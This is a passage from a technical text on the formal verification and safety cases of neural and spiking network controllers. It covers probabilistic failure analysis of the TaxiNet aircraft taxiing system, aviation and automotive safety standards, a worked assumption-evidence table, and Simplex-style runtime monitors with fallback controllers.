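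The contract doesn't show how dangerous it is when a network sometimes exceeds the limit. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often TaxiNet makes each kind of error, built those rates into a Markov chain of the whole system, and used PRISM to compute the probability of failure. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones, so they analysed the two conditions separately.

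| Lighting, 20 steps each | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

These figures apply if there is a probability of at least 0.9 that the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight ahead. The pooled figure would mislead both an operator who taxis only by day and one who taxis only at night.

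Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for chaining such periods, a form of assume-guarantee reasoning over time. If each period fails with probability at most ε and always ends in conditions that allow the next to begin, then the probability of any failure in k periods is at most 1 − (1−ε)^k. With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the bound is 0.63, so a system that runs all day needs a far smaller ε.

The model draws a new perception error at each step, based only on the current state and lighting. Real errors often persist, since a shadow that causes an error now will probably cause another a moment later. If a network is wrong 10 per cent of the time and three errors in a row cause an accident, the probability of an accident in any given three steps is 0.001 when errors are independent, but could be close to 0.1 when errors always last at least three steps.

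TaxiNet isn't a spiking network, but the method treats the network as a black box, so it could be applied to one. The persistence problem would then be worse, because potential left over from one image can influence the next estimate, as happened between recordings in Dikmen's speech classifier. Resetting all potentials between images would prevent this carryover.

### What standards and the law ask for

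A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers in several industries must produce a safety case or something similar, and industry standards differ in how much weight they give to formal proof.

Aviation has the most explicit rules. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the standard for airborne software, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and developers must justify every assumption behind it and still run tests on the actual computer. In separate guidance for machine learning, EASA, the European aviation safety agency, treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model is stable and robust. EASA also asks for evidence about the training data, which no proof about the finished network can supply.

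IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends formal methods more strongly as the required level of safety rises. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, lists formal verification of software as one recommended technique at its two highest safety levels. Both standards predate the wide use of trained networks in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI system meets its safety requirements.

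The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't require a formal proof. An amendment moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

None of these documents explains how to turn a theorem about a spiking network into certification evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, still lists mapping formal results to safety standards as future work. The agenda concerns large general-purpose models inside vehicles and robots, but its main argument applies equally to small spiking networks. Evidence about a component does not by itself show that the system is safe, and a local guarantee is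 meaningful only once someone has shown that its assumptions hold.

Zheng and colleagues name four open problems: turning informal requirements into precise ones, keeping a system's internal description of the world accurate, combining different kinds of evidence, and keeping the argument valid as the system changes. A faster solver would not fix most of these problems.

### An example argument

Suppose the example plant has a three-level spiking controller, and the designer wants to claim that |x| never exceeds 5. To support this claim, the designer needs at least the following.

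| Assumption | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| x starts between −3 and 3, with no command pending | Check at every start | Measurement |
| x grows by at most 20% a step, and outside forces move it by at most 0.01 a step | Experiments on the machine | Measurement |
| The sensor is never off by more than 0.4 | Calibration and field tests | Measurement |
| The network outputs −1 for every estimate of 3 or more, 1 for every estimate of −3 or less, and never pushes outwards in between | Solver proof that covers every potential the neurons can have at the start of a calculation | Proof |
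| Each command takes effect at most one step late | Bound on computing and delivery time, plus timing tests | Proof and measurement |
| The chip computes the verified network | Equivalence checks, reading back the weights, self-tests | Proof and measurement |
| The weights stay fixed | On-chip learning disabled | Inspection |
| The actuator applies exactly the commanded push | Bench tests | Measurement |

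The argument holds by a narrow margin. The sensor may read slightly under 3 when x is 3.4. Because of the delay, x can then grow for two more steps before the first push, to 1.2 × 1.2 × 3.4 ≈ 4.90, and outside forces can add 0.02. From there the push of −1 outweighs the growth by less than 0.01 a step. If the sensor could be off by 0.5, x could reach 5.04 and the argument would fail, although the proof about the network would still be valid.

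Only one row rests on proof alone. That proof is valuable because it covers every estimate the sensor can deliver, including ones that never came up in tests. But it can't make up for weakness in the other rows. If five of them each fail with a probability of 0.001 during a mission, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 0.005, by the union bound, and a better proof about the network doesn't lower that limit. A designer with limited time might improve safety more by adding a second sensor than by proving another theorem about the network.

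The table also shows which results a designer can reuse. If a new camera has an error of at most 0.3, only the sensor's row changes. If the designer retrains the network, they have to redo its proof and recheck its timing, but the measurements of the plant remain valid.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Some assumptions can be checked while the machine runs. In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, a capable but unproved controller, such as a large network, does the normal work. A monitor checks the assumptions and, if one fails, hands control to a simple controller with a verified safety property, which might brake, hover or slow the machine down. The safety argument then doesn't need a proof about the large network, so long as the monitor reacts in time and the fallback works.

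Many spiking contracts are suited to monitoring. For example, a counter of a few bits can check that the gap between input spikes never exceeds three steps. A useful monitor for a robustness certificate is harder to build. It has to test whether a new image lies close to one of the verified images, and if the certified regions are small, nearly every real image would fall outside them and trigger the monitor.

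Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties can't be monitored at all, because they depend on physical quantities that no sensor measures, on future behaviour, or on calculations that take too long. The sensor limit in the example belongs to the first group, because the monitor has no access to the true x and so can't compare the estimate with the true value.

The monitor can check whether successive estimates are consistent. If all the assumptions hold, the new estimate differs from 1.2 times the old one plus the applied push by at most 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.01 = 0.89. A sudden jump of 2 would raise the alarm. But if the sensor drifts by 0.05 a step, the discrepancy is only about 0.75 when the sensor's error reaches 4, ten times the permitted value. This is below the 0.89 limit, so the monitor raises no alarm. Comparing the sensor with an independent second one would reveal the drift,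 unless both drift together.

The monitor also has to allow for the time the fallback needs to take over. Suppose this takes two steps, during which a faulty controller pushes outwards with full force. If x starts at 1.94, it reaches 3.33 and then 4.99, which the fallback can just contain if no outside force acts. The monitor therefore has to step in by the time x reaches 1.94, well before the main controller would normally start to push. Switching within one step would raise this limit to 3.33 and give the main controller a much wider range of x to work in.

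A conservative monitor also interrupts often. When Păsăreanu and colleagues added their monitor to the taxiing model, they used PRISM to confirm that the aircraft never violated its safety limits. But the probability that the monitor would abort the run approached 1 as the run grew longer. It rose more slowly when the network was more accurate.

Stopping is acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway, but not in the air. Similarly, switching off an infusion pump protects against an overdose but can cause an underdose if the patient depends on the next dose. This fallback therefore needs its own safety argument, which includes assumptions about the patient that no proof about neurons can establish.
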